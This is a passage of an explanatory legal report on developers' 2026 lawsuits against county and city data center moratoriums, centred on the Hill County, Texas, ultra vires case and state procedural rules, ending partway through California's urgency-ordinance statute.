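# Developers' lawsuits against local data center moratoriums in 2026: the legal grounds and the rulings

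## How local moratoriums work, and which developers sued

A data center is a building that houses networked computers, which store and process data for cloud services, online payments, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of data center lawsuits by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the biggest centers need hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They can also need substations, backup generators and a lot of cooling water. As developers looked for sites across the United States in 2025 and 2026, residents objected to the noise, the water use and the strain on the grid. Many cities and counties responded with a moratorium, which is a temporary government halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. Others passed bans, which have no end date.

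Some developers sued in 2026, arguing that a county had no power to impose a moratorium or had skipped steps that state law requires. Several argued that they had already gained the right to go ahead with their projects under older rules. The remaining claims rest on the US Constitution's guarantees of due process, equal protection and payment for property that a government takes.

### What a moratorium stops

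A developer usually needs several local approvals before construction can start. If the zoning map does not allow a data center on the site, the owner asks for a rezoning; site plans come next, and then demolition and building permits. A moratorium can stop this process at whichever steps the ordinance names. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026, Newsweek) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center until June 30, 2027. The council voted 5–0 on November 9, 2026, to extend an existing moratorium to that date, so the end date in a first ordinance is a poor guide to when a city will accept applications again.

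Nashville's Metro Council, which legislates for the merged city and county, approved a moratorium on data center permitting through December 1, according to Techstrong.it. The data center company DC BLOX alleges that the city then stopped work on the company's demolition and building permits.

Other counties have no such permits to withhold. Hill County, Texas, has no zoning plan and requires no building permits, and in May 2026 its commissioners barred the start of construction itself in the unincorporated part of the county. The developer RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) described how such a pause can delay a project for longer than the pause itself. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was about to assign large new power users to a one-time study of the transmission system, and it would admit only projects that held every discretionary local approval or needed none. After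 the vote, RCM Hill could no longer attest that it needed none, and it expected to lose a year or more if it missed the summer deadlines.

Most moratoriums run six to twelve months, according to Bommarito's open dataset *Moratorium Nation* (2026), although some are shorter. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with a 100-day moratorium in July 2025. The working paper *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) traces it to a single proposed campus on about 95 acres. Such an origin is fairly common, and it later helps a developer argue that officials were targeting its project.

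Moratoriums are often loosely drafted. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, covering solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage as well as data centers, and found that 59% did not define the use they regulated and 77% contained no exemptions. Without an exemption, a moratorium stops projects halfway through permitting as well as those not yet proposed. Without a definition, it is unclear who is covered. According to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026), Chatham County, North Carolina, treats cryptocurrency mining as a land use separate from data centers, while a bitcoin company suing in Tennessee describes its mine as a type of data center.

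Local governments should use the time a moratorium gives them. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that officials had mostly designed their moratoriums as pauses in which to write development standards. This involves studying power demand, water and noise, holding hearings, and then adopting permanent rules such as setbacks from homes, noise limits and conditions on water use. Bommarito advises local officials to assign these tasks to particular staff and set milestones, because courts tend to be skeptical of a pause with no work plan. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026), published by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, provides a checklist of what to study. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* that the pause may matter less to a project than the rules a government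 writes during it, which remain after the pause ends.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. In September 2025, Hawkins County, Tennessee, banned all data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The ban took effect immediately and included no procedure for variances or special permits. The suit against it raises many of the same legal questions as the moratorium cases, but the county cannot argue that the plaintiff only has to wait for the restriction to expire.

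### Where a city or county gets the power

US cities and counties get all their land-use power from the states. The states hold the police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, and delegate parts of it to local governments by statute. Bommarito traces today's zoning statutes in all fifty states to a model act that the US Department of Commerce circulated in the 1920s. If the delegation does not cover a moratorium, the moratorium is ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of the body that adopted it, and therefore void, even if its purpose is sensible.

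How far the delegation extends depends on which of two presumptions a state applies. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state granted expressly, those that the express grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its declared purposes. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt against the local government. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, by Bommarito's count, and many of them mix the two, with home rule for cities and the stricter rule for counties or townships. A moratorium can therefore be lawful in a city but void in the surrounding county. In Texas, for example, cities have zoning authority, but counties typically lack the power to block development, as The Texas Tribune (2026) explained in its coverage of Hill County.

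Bommarito found 13 states with statutes that expressly address moratoriums and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where local governments may not impose them. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, publicly concluded that it could not lawfully freeze data center applications under the state's rule.

Loudoun changed its zoning rules instead. Data centers there had been a by-right use, which meant that staff had to issue a permit if the plans met the written standards. The county made them a conditional use, which needs a special exception that officials can deny after weighing the particular project. Much of the litigation depends on this distinction. A company with by-right land can argue that it was already legally entitled to a permit when the moratorium began. A company that still needed a favorable vote has a much weaker legal claim, even if it spent as much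 money. This is why the developer suing Chatham County relies so heavily on a county zoning permit that, according to WilmerHale, confirmed its data center as a "use permitted by right."

Where local governments have the power to impose a moratorium, courts give them a good deal of room in using it. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), the decision that upheld zoning, the US Supreme Court held that a zoning classification stands if its validity is "fairly debatable." Bommarito argues that a moratorium with a legitimate planning purpose meets this standard almost by definition. A developer who argues only that the pause is unwise will lose, so the complaints concentrate on the government's authority, its procedure and the developer's prior rights.

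### How many moratoriums there are

In the latest dated count, Scripps journalists reported on October 7, 2026, that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban (KGTV, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) listed more, 632 jurisdictions as of September 10, based on the meetings, agendas and minutes that the company GatherGov follows in more than 9,000 cities and other local governments.

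Trackers count different things, so the number of moratoriums almost certainly did not fall by 130 in four weeks. Some of the totals published over the summer included restrictions short of a halt. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 500 towns and counties that "block or restrict" data centers, and Arnold & Porter cited a Heatmap News count of over 530 local laws that seek to ban or restrict them. A search of meeting records will also pick up small townships that no newspaper covers. If bans are included, 500 to 630 is a fair estimate for the fall of 2026.

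Bommarito's count is older, from April 2026, but its method is the most open. He identified 222 moratoriums in 30 states from about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, minutes and news articles. Of these, 148 were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired, been rescinded or given way to new rules. Most covered data centers and the rest covered solar, wind and battery projects, so the number of data center moratoriums in force that month was well below 222. The number of moratoriums has grown since then. Arnold & Porter, citing the same tracker, reported 80 new moratoriums in June 2026 alone, compared with 59 in all of 2025. In Georgia, one of the leading states, almost 40 local governments have approved some form of moratorium, according to a Georgia Tech tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

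Most of these measures have probably never stopped a developer. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. The article covers fewer bans than later counts do, but its findings would help explain why hundreds of moratoriums have led to so few lawsuits, since a county with no data center proposal before it has no developer to sue it.

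### Two routes to court

A developer can sue in state court, arguing that the moratorium conflicts with state statutes because the county lacked the power to impose it, held no proper hearing or ignored a right that state law protects. The developer can win without proving a violation of the US Constitution.

Developers can also sue in federal court under Section 1983 (42 U.S.C. § 1983), which lets people sue local governments and officials for violating federal constitutional rights. The statute creates no rights of its own, so a plaintiff must show a deprivation of something the Constitution protects, and a breach of a state zoning statute is not enough. If the federal claim is valid, the court can also hear state-law claims that arise from the same dispute, and developers often add them. RCM Hill combined a claim for an uncompensated taking with the argument that Texas counties have no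 power to impose moratoriums. Federal law also allows a court to award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins under Section 1983, which can be a significant expense for a rural county.

A developer that sues in state court may end up in federal court, because a defendant can generally move the case there if the complaint includes a federal claim. Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township, New Jersey, in state court, and the case has since moved to federal court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026).

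Developers ask for three kinds of relief, often all in one complaint:

- A declaration that the measure is void. This puts the earlier rules back in force, but the developer still has to obtain whatever permits those rules require.
- An injunction, which orders the government to stop enforcing the measure. It can cover everyone or only the plaintiff. The bitcoin company suing Hawkins County asked for the first and, failing that, the second.
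- Damages. RCM Hill claimed more than $100 million and Hexa Builders $300 million. These usually depend on the constitutional claims, since a ruling that a county exceeded its powers under state law does not ordinarily bring money with it.

A lawsuit can easily outlast a twelve-month moratorium, so a developer who waits for final judgment may win a ruling against a measure that no longer exists. To avoid this, the developer can seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that bars the local government from enforcing the measure while the case is decided. Under the federal test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal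 appeals courts differ on whether a strong showing on one of these points can make up for a weaker one on another, and state courts apply their own versions of the test.

Irreparable harm means harm that a later payment could not repair. This is harder to show for a company that has just put a dollar figure on its losses, because the county can reply that money would be enough. In its complaint, RCM Hill tried to avoid this problem by citing the ERCOT deadlines. It argued that in June the court could still prevent the loss of its place in a one-time study, but could not restore that place the following year.

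### The suits, and when developers filed them

Three of the lawsuits were filed by the end of May 2026, though many readers first heard of these cases in August. The Hawkins County complaint is dated March 31, and WUOT, a Tennessee public radio station, covered it on April 10 in *Conservative think tank calls local data center ban 'unconstitutional'* (2026). Dixon (2026) reported the Chatham County suit on April 27 in *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*. RCM Hill filed its complaint in the Hill County case on May 27. On August 12, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* relayed a Bloomberg Law report that a few developers had started taking local governments to court, and described the Hill County and Hawkins County cases as examples. DC BLOX sued Nashville that same month.

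*Amid US community pushback on data centers, developers fight back in court* (Miller, 2026) described "a growing wave of lawsuits" on July 29, before the August coverage. The suits had been increasing since the spring, and the national press began covering them in the summer.

The table lists the suits in rough order of filing. Where the exact filing date is uncertain, it gives the date by which the case was under way. "Vested rights" are a landowner's rights to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier date. The details of the Hawkins County case come from ExoticRidge's *Complaint* (2026).

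| Plaintiff and local government | Court and filing date | Project | Grounds pleaded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExoticRidge Crypto Company v. Hawkins County, Tennessee | Federal court, Eastern District of Tennessee; complaint dated March 31, 2026 | Bitcoin mine running on its own gas generators | Due process; equal protection; vested rights; total exclusion of a lawful business; breach of zoning procedure and of the open meetings law | ExoticRidge |
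| ECO TIP West v. Chatham County, North Carolina | Chatham County Superior Court; by April 27, 2026 | 750-megawatt data center | Breach of state moratorium rules; vested rights | North State Journal; Dixon |
| RCM Hill v. Hill County, Texas | Federal court, Western District of Texas (Waco); May 27, 2026 | 1,235-megawatt data center | Lack of power; uncompensated taking; due process | RCM Hill |
| Hexa Builders v. Monroe Township, New Jersey | New Jersey Superior Court, June 5, 2026; later moved to federal court | Data center of 1 million square feet, and a warehouse | Equal protection; free speech | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
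| A data center developer v. Imperial County, California | By July 28, 2026 | What would be California's largest data center | No "current and immediate threat" to justify an emergency ordinance | WilmerHale |
| Thor Equities and others v. City of Urbana, Ohio | Federal court, Southern District of Ohio; by August 14, 2026 | Data center | Lack of power under state law; defects of procedure | Arnold & Porter |
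| DC BLOX v. Nashville, Tennessee | Federal court; August 2026 | Data center awaiting demolition and building permits | Vested rights; unequal treatment | Techstrong.it |

Raeden has also sued the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, and there are suits against DeKalb County, Georgia; Eagan, Minnesota; Cave City, Kentucky; and Greene County, Missouri. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing v. City of Imperial is a federal case separate from the one against Imperial County. Arnold & Porter cites it for a First Amendment claim that city officials retaliated against the developer.

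ExoticRidge mines bitcoin, ECO TIP West is a land development company, and Hexa Builders is a real estate developer, although headlines describe AI companies suing towns. ExoticRidge already runs two small mines in Kentucky and planned to power its Hawkins County mine with ethane that a neighboring gas plant burns off as waste. Lawyers from the Beacon Center of Tennessee, a conservative think tank, represent the company.

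RCM Hill has contracts to buy its site, more than 800 acres of farmland, for over $80 million. It assembles land, power and permissions into a package to sell to a data center operator. It had spent nearly $1 million on the project when the commissioners voted. The company says that talks with possible tenants then stopped abruptly and that investors lost interest in funding the $61.75 million deposit it needed to keep its place with ERCOT. The moratorium threatens nearly everything such a company has to sell, while a large technology firm that needs computing space can look in another county.

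## Ultra vires: whether the county had the power to impose a moratorium

RCM Hill's first claim was that Hill County's vote had no legal effect, because Texas has never given its counties the power to stop anyone from building a data center. This ultra vires argument did not depend on how much money the company stood to lose. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates, calls it the principal and perhaps the strongest line of attack on county regulation in Texas. The firm advises investors in data center projects, so it has an interest in saying this, but Hill County's own attorney had told the commissioners much the same thing before they voted.

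### How the argument works

Texas applies Dillon's Rule to its counties. RCM Hill relied on *Canales v. Laughlin* (1948), in which the Texas Supreme Court said that a county's governing body, called the commissioners court, has no general authority over county business.

According to RCM Hill, no Texas statute expressly lets a county impose a moratorium, so the county would have to show that some other power implies this one. Under *Foster v. City of Waco* (1923), which states Dillon's Rule for Texas, an implied power must be indispensable. The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule again in *State v. Hollins* (2020), after the clerk of Harris County planned to mail a ballot application to every registered voter. The court found no statute that authorized the mailing and ruled against the clerk.

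Texas counties have some powers that affect construction, such as managing roads, regulating subdivisions and, in Hill County, issuing permits for septic systems. RCM Hill replied that a county can do all of this without halting construction across its territory. Commissioners may find it easier to plan roads while nobody is building, but under *Foster* a county does not have an implied power merely because it would be convenient.

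A measure beyond the county's powers is void whatever its merits, so evidence that data centers would drain local wells does not help the county. The developer has to show that the moratorium affects it, but not that it held a permit or that officials singled it out. A judge can decide the question from the statutes alone, which matters to a company with a deadline a few weeks away.

The same argument is much weaker against a city. In Texas, a city of more than 5,000 people can adopt a home-rule charter, which gives it a general police power. RCM Hill's complaint acknowledges this contrast with counties, citing *City of San Antonio v. City of Boerne* (2003). A developer suing a home-rule city must therefore find a law that the moratorium violates. Texas statutes permit city moratoriums under certain conditions, so a suit against a Texas city is more likely to be about whether the city met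 those conditions.

Zoning power also helps a local government defend a moratorium, because a city that decides which uses belong on which land can plausibly argue that a short pause to rewrite its zoning map is part of that job. A county with no zoning map can't make that argument. Developers have still brought ultra vires claims against governments that have zoning. Thor Equities pleaded that the city of Urbana, Ohio, lacked the power to impose a moratorium, and ExoticRidge's suit over the Hawkins County ban includes an ultra vires count.

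*Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported that developers plan to put almost half of Texas's future data centers in unincorporated areas, which now have 12% of its current ones. Local governments have the least power in these areas.

### What Hill County adopted

The commissioners passed the "Green Energy and Data Center Moratorium" by three votes to two on May 12, 2026. It was to halt new construction for up to a year. The agenda item also covered large-scale energy storage and power generation. Other kinds of industrial development could go ahead, according to RCM Hill.

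Section 4 of the moratorium let the commissioners grant waivers. RCM Hill complained that the section did not specify how to apply, when the county had to answer, or what would justify a refusal. Applicants had to show that they complied with state and federal laws, but the section did not list those laws.

The waiver made RCM Hill's position with ERCOT worse, though the commissioners may have meant it as a concession to developers. To qualify for ERCOT's one-time study, called Batch Zero, the company had been attesting that it needed no discretionary local approvals. It relied on a letter signed by County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners court, about the county's lack of zoning and building permits. Once the moratorium passed, the project needed a waiver that the commissioners could refuse.

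On the day of the vote, a transmission company told RCM Hill that ERCOT had approved both of the project's technical studies, which made the project eligible for Batch Zero. RCM Hill then had until July 10 to submit its attestations and until July 24 to post its deposit. ERCOT would classify the projects on August 7, and any project it excluded would wait for a later study. The complaint puts that delay at "a year or more" in one place and roughly two years in another.

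To address this problem, RCM Hill asked the court to declare that the moratorium did not count as a discretionary approval that the project still lacked. It also asked the court to forbid county officials from telling ERCOT, the utilities, investors or lenders that the moratorium was valid. The declaration follows fairly directly from the ultra vires argument. The second request went much further because it would have restricted what elected officials could say to third parties about their own ordinance.

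### The advice before the vote, and the claims against three officials

The commissioners discussed the legal problem in public. According to the complaint, which draws on a recording of the meeting, Brassell said of the moratorium, "it's illegal." Commissioner Scotty Hawkins favored a pause but wanted to do it the right way. Commissioner Jim Holcomb answered that there was no right way, because a moratorium was against the law. A member then asked County Attorney David Holmes whether some revision would make it legal. Holmes said they could revise it however they wanted, and added, "I don't believe you have the legal authority to enact [a moratorium]." The last word or two are garbled in the recording, and RCM Hill's lawyers supplied the words in brackets.

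Brassell and Holcomb voted for the measure anyway, with Commissioner Larry Crumpton. Hawkins voted against it. The next day RCM Hill demanded in writing that the county rescind the moratorium by May 20. When the county did not, the company sued it and the three officials who had voted yes.

RCM Hill sued the three officials partly because Texas's rules on government immunity generally bar an ultra vires suit against the governmental body itself. Under *City of El Paso v. Heinrich* (2009), the plaintiff sues the responsible officials in their official capacity and can obtain an order governing their future conduct, but usually cannot recover money for past conduct. Federal courts tend to dismiss official-capacity claims as duplicates of the claim against the county, as RCM Hill acknowledged in its complaint.

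RCM Hill also sued the three commissioners in their individual capacities under its due process count, which put their own money at risk. This claim was harder to win because legislators generally have immunity for their votes, and RCM Hill concedes in its complaint that immunity may protect the commissioners here. It tried to avoid the problem by challenging enforcement of the moratorium rather than the vote, but the moratorium lasted only about three weeks, which left little enforcement to sue over.

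The remarks at the meeting were embarrassing for the county, but they matter less to the ultra vires claim than their space in the complaint suggests. A county's powers don't depend on what its commissioners believe, so if a statute had authorized the moratorium, Brassell's comment would not have made it void. The remarks were more useful to RCM Hill on due process, where it had to show that the officials' conduct was arbitrary or shocking.

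### What the county could say in its defense

Hill County's officials defended the moratorium mainly as a matter of health and safety. Several data center builders had approached the county within a few weeks, and Holcomb told the May meeting that they were "coming faster than we can keep up with," according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). He called it a public health and safety matter that the commissioners needed to take on. The moratorium referred to the public welfare and to the county's duties under state law, but RCM Hill objected that it did not identify a statute.

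The Texas attorney general had already rejected a similar defense in *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), which concerned a draft moratorium on commercial solar projects in Franklin County. That county's attorney had also advised the commissioners that they lacked the power to impose one. The draft relied on sections of the Transportation Code that let commissioners make rules about roads, according to a client summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

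The attorney general also considered section 121.003 of the Health and Safety Code, which is probably the closest thing in Texas law to what Holcomb had in mind. It lets a commissioners court enforce any law reasonably necessary to protect public health. But Mondaq's *Texas AG Provides Guidance on Local Efforts to Curb Solar Development*, a reprint of the Baker Botts summary, explains that Texas courts read "enforce" to mean carrying out an existing law. Franklin County's moratorium would have created a new rule, so section 121.003 did not authorize it. Hill County's moratorium also created a new rule, and there is no obvious reason for a court to treat data centers differently from solar panels on this point.

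Attorney general opinions do not bind Texas courts, though judges often find them persuasive. The 2023 opinion also did not rule out every solar moratorium. A county would have a better case than Hill County did if it could show that it needed a moratorium to carry out a specific statutory duty. Under *Foster*, though, it would still lose if the judge had a reasonable doubt about its power to impose one.

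### The repeal, the checklist and the settlement

On June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium. Brassell still called the moratorium a success, because some of the less desirable projects had left the county and officials had gained time to learn about others. "Ultimately, we would have loved to have just been able to stop every project," Brassell told Goldenstein.

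At the same meeting, the county adopted a checklist and a review procedure for major industrial developments. They cover subjects including water, traffic, noise and public notices (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*). Developers must submit detailed information about each project before they proceed. Brassell said the checklist was on firmer legal ground than the moratorium and drew its authority from "various state statutes," but did not name them.

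The checklist may be easier to defend than the moratorium, but the county needs a grant of power for it too. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) notes that the county's authority for the new process is still in question. If the county can only collect and publish the information, a developer has little reason to sue. But if construction has to wait until the commissioners are satisfied, the checklist works like a moratorium on one project at a time, and a developer could challenge it with the arguments RCM Hill used in May.

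K&L Gates also says the quick repeal appears to validate RCM Hill's view of county power. The inference is reasonable given what Holmes had told the commissioners, but a rural county facing a claim for more than $100 million might well have backed down even if it thought it had a decent case.

The repeal did not end the suit right away. The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026) reports that Holmes told a commissioners' meeting on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal, but RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the case. The company had also asked for compensation for the time the moratorium was in force, and a repeal does not automatically end such a claim.

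By mid-July the two sides had settled. KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County* reported that RCM Hill withdrew the suit and Hill County agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees. That is a thousandth of what RCM Hill had demanded. The repeal mattered far more to the company than the fees, because it had already removed the obstacle to its Batch Zero attestations. Brassell said the money would come from a contingency fund and that the suit felt "like a loss in many ways," but that the county had drawn the state's attention.

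Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026) lists Christopher R. Wolfe as the judge. The case ended without a ruling on whether Hill County had the power to impose a moratorium. Other Texas counties can learn from it what a moratorium may cost them, but it set no precedent, and a county can still test the law in court.

A Texas county needs a grant of power from the state to impose a moratorium. That requirement applies to Van Zandt County, which passed a moratorium on new green energy projects in February, as well as to Hill County, though a Hillsboro resident told KXXV that Hill County could have avoided the trouble by copying Van Zandt.

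### Hood County

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium before Hill County did. In February 2026, with at least four data center projects under consideration, residents testified for hours in favor of a six-month pause, but the commissioners rejected it 3–2. According to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*, the draft cited Chapter 231, Subchapter K, of the Local Government Code as a source of power to regulate development. This at least gave Hood County a specific provision to argue from.

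Shortly before the vote, the commissioners learned that two Republican state lawmakers, Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson, had written to ask Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*. The lawmakers also pointed to HB 2559, a state law that regulates moratoriums by cities but does not cover counties. That omission counts against the county because Texas counties have only the powers that state law grants them expressly or by necessary implication.

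E&E News' *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* reported that the commissioners voted down a moratorium a second time and that the county asked Paxton how much authority it had. A Texas Secretary of State notice describes the question as whether Hood County may declare a moratorium on industrial development. At about the same time, Delta County sent a broader request, asking whether counties have any express authority to impose a temporary or indefinite moratorium on solar, wind and battery projects or data centers, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*. Paxton does not appear to have answered either request. An answer would not bind the courts, but it would guide the advice of every county attorney in Texas.

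Hood County did win a data center case in July 2026, on a different question. National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital wanted to build two campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, and had submitted a concept plan to the county. State law gives a county 30 days to act on a development plan. The developers argued that the county had missed that deadline and that the law therefore treated their plan as approved.

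The county replied that a concept plan was not a development plan. The statute's definition of a development plan includes preliminary plats, subdivision plans, site plans, general plans and land development applications. District Judge Bryan Bufkin sided with the county and dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the developers cannot bring it again in the same form, according to Rivas Valenzuela's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The judge granted a plea to the jurisdiction, a defendant's objection that the court has no power to hear the case. The developers had indicated in court filings that they would appeal. The phrase "land development application" is fairly broad, which gives them an argument on appeal.

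For now, the ruling settles that these developers did not win approval by default. It did not decide whether a Texas county can impose a moratorium, because Hood County had not imposed one. It also did not establish that the county may refuse a data center that meets every requirement in state law. The order left the county's review in place without expanding its grounds for rejecting a project, so Rivas Valenzuela's claim that it reinforces the county's authority to review large projects and weigh their effects on water and rural character seems too broad.

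### Logan County, Illinois

The County Board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, while Hut 8 was seeking to build a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham. The state's attorney, who serves as the county's lawyer, then declared the moratorium invalid, although no developer had sued. By early July, the county was on track to consider Hut 8's land-use applications as soon as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

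Hill County's lawyer gave similar advice before the vote, but the commissioners ignored it, which cost the county $100,000. In Logan County, the lawyer's view prevailed. A judge might have disagreed with it, but a county board would struggle to defend a moratorium that its own attorney had called invalid.

Illinois counties also start from a stronger position than Texas counties because they can zone. On November 6, Circuit Judge Adam Giganti dismissed a data center lawsuit in neighboring Sangamon County. The case did not involve a moratorium, but the judge wrote that the County Board has authority to regulate "zoning, public health and building safety," among other things (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*). A developer challenging a moratorium in Illinois would therefore have to argue that the power to decide zoning applications does not include the power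 to stop considering them for a year, which is a closer question than the one in Texas.

### Governor Abbott's pause

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state to data center companies, but began to change course in June 2026. In a letter, he urged the Legislature to pass statewide rules in 2027, including requirements that data centers pay for their own grid connections and use closed-loop water systems, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026).

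On August 3, Abbott went further and told the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the process of connecting to the grid before approving any more connections. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) explains that each project must disclose its power and water use, its public subsidies, its owners and what it has done to limit its effects on neighbors. A project that does not meet the state's requirements cannot connect. The directive set no deadline for the audit.

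ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero, a state-level delay that affected the whole group. The postponement included the classifications due on August 7, and RCM Hill had sued in May largely to be ready for that date.

The pause was narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but the pause left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) told a Texas House committee that a true moratorium would also suspend construction, land purchases, zoning changes and tax breaks. It warned that a pause on grid connections could encourage developers to build their own gas plants on site. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special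 session of the Legislature.

Abbott extended the pause to state environmental permits on September 21 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). He ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits sought by data centers until ERCOT finished its audit (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *Gov. Abbott Orders Halt to Texas Data Center Permits Pending State Audits*). The order does not seem to have stopped all permitting, as Public Citizen and FracTracker counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks that followed (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

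Abbott's orders tell state agencies how to use their existing powers. They do not give counties the power to impose a moratorium, because county powers come from the Texas constitution and the Legislature, and a governor cannot add to them by letter. A county that passed a moratorium now would face the same ultra vires claim that Hill County did.

The state's pause on grid approvals could still affect a lawsuit. RCM Hill told the court that only the county's moratorium was keeping it from making its attestations to ERCOT. While the pause lasts, a developer will find it harder to blame a county for the delay or to persuade a judge that it urgently needs an injunction. The developer could still ask for a declaration that the moratorium is void. Only the Legislature could change the answer to that claim, by giving counties the power they now lack, and it cannot do so before 2027 unless Abbott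 calls a special session.

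## State rules on findings and procedure

Many states let local governments impose moratoriums, so RCM Hill's argument about county power would fail there. A developer can still argue that officials violated the state's conditions for using that power. This claim is narrower, because a government that loses can often correct the mistake and vote again. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing won on this ground against Imperial County, California, in August 2026, because the county's supervisors had left required content out of two ordinances.

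### The usual conditions

A change to local zoning rules normally takes weeks or months. Officials publish a notice, a planning body reviews the proposal, and residents speak at a hearing before the elected members vote. A developer who reads the notice can file an application before the new rules take effect. Officials often adopt a moratorium to prevent a rush of such applications, and some states let them do so without the usual steps. In exchange, the state may require a special majority, a short time limit, or written findings that explain why the matter could not wait.

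Without such a shortcut, a moratorium may have to follow the ordinary zoning procedure. Bradley Hauge, the state's attorney in Logan County, Illinois, declared the county's moratorium invalid for this reason. He told Illinois Times that the measure should have gone to the county's Zoning Board of Appeals for an advisory vote and then to public hearings. The County Board had taken neither step.

Hut 8, the company that wanted to build there, emailed county officials on June 16, 2026, to say that the moratorium was not binding and to threaten legal action, according to the board's vice chair, Dale Nelson. Hauge advised the board two days later. In February, an earlier 60-day moratorium had also passed without the advisory vote, and Hauge did not explain why it had stood.

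Kentucky Industrial Alliance makes a similar argument in its suit against Cave City, Kentucky. WNKY's *Lawsuit reveals Cave City Data Center proposal* reports the company's claim that the council acted without the planning commission's review and ignored the notice and hearing rules in Kentucky's zoning statutes. The company sued the city, its council and the local planning commission on June 8 (Wilson, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Cave City data center moratorium*). It wants a judge to make officials consider a development plan it submitted before the 12-month moratorium took effect.

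A government can fix a missed hearing by holding one, but it may lose valuable time. Hut 8 submitted its applications in late June, and Logan County's zoning officer deemed them complete on June 29. If the board now adopted a moratorium correctly, it would have to decide how to handle the applications already on file.

State statutes also limit how long a moratorium can last, and often tie the limit to a study. In Washington State, a local government can impose a moratorium for six months, or for up to a year if it has a work plan for related studies. It can adopt the moratorium before holding a hearing, but must then hold one within 60 days. Minnesota allows a city to halt development for up to a year if it is conducting or has authorized a study of new land-use rules. Dixon reported that ECO TIP West accuses Chatham County of violating North Carolina's moratorium statute.

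The law firm Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* lists missing notice, hearings and findings among the grounds for challenging a moratorium. Findings are the easiest of these requirements to underestimate. They are harder to check than whether a hearing took place, because an ordinance can include findings that don't establish what the statute requires.

### California's urgency ordinance

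Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city or county impose a moratorium immediately, without the notice and hearing that a zoning change normally needs. Officials must be considering or studying new rules, or intend to study them within a reasonable time. The moratorium can cover only uses that may conflict with those rules.

Four-fifths of the governing body must vote for the ordinance, which means four supervisors on a five-member county board. The ordinance lasts 45 days. After giving notice and holding a public hearing, the board can extend it by ten months and fifteen days, and later by one more year, for a maximum of about two years. Each extension also needs a four-fifths vote. Ten days before an ordinance expires, the board must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem that led to the moratorium.

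A condition in subdivision (c) of the statute decided the Imperial County case. In the ordinance, officials must find that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat." They must also find that this threat would follow if they approved more permits or other entitlements.

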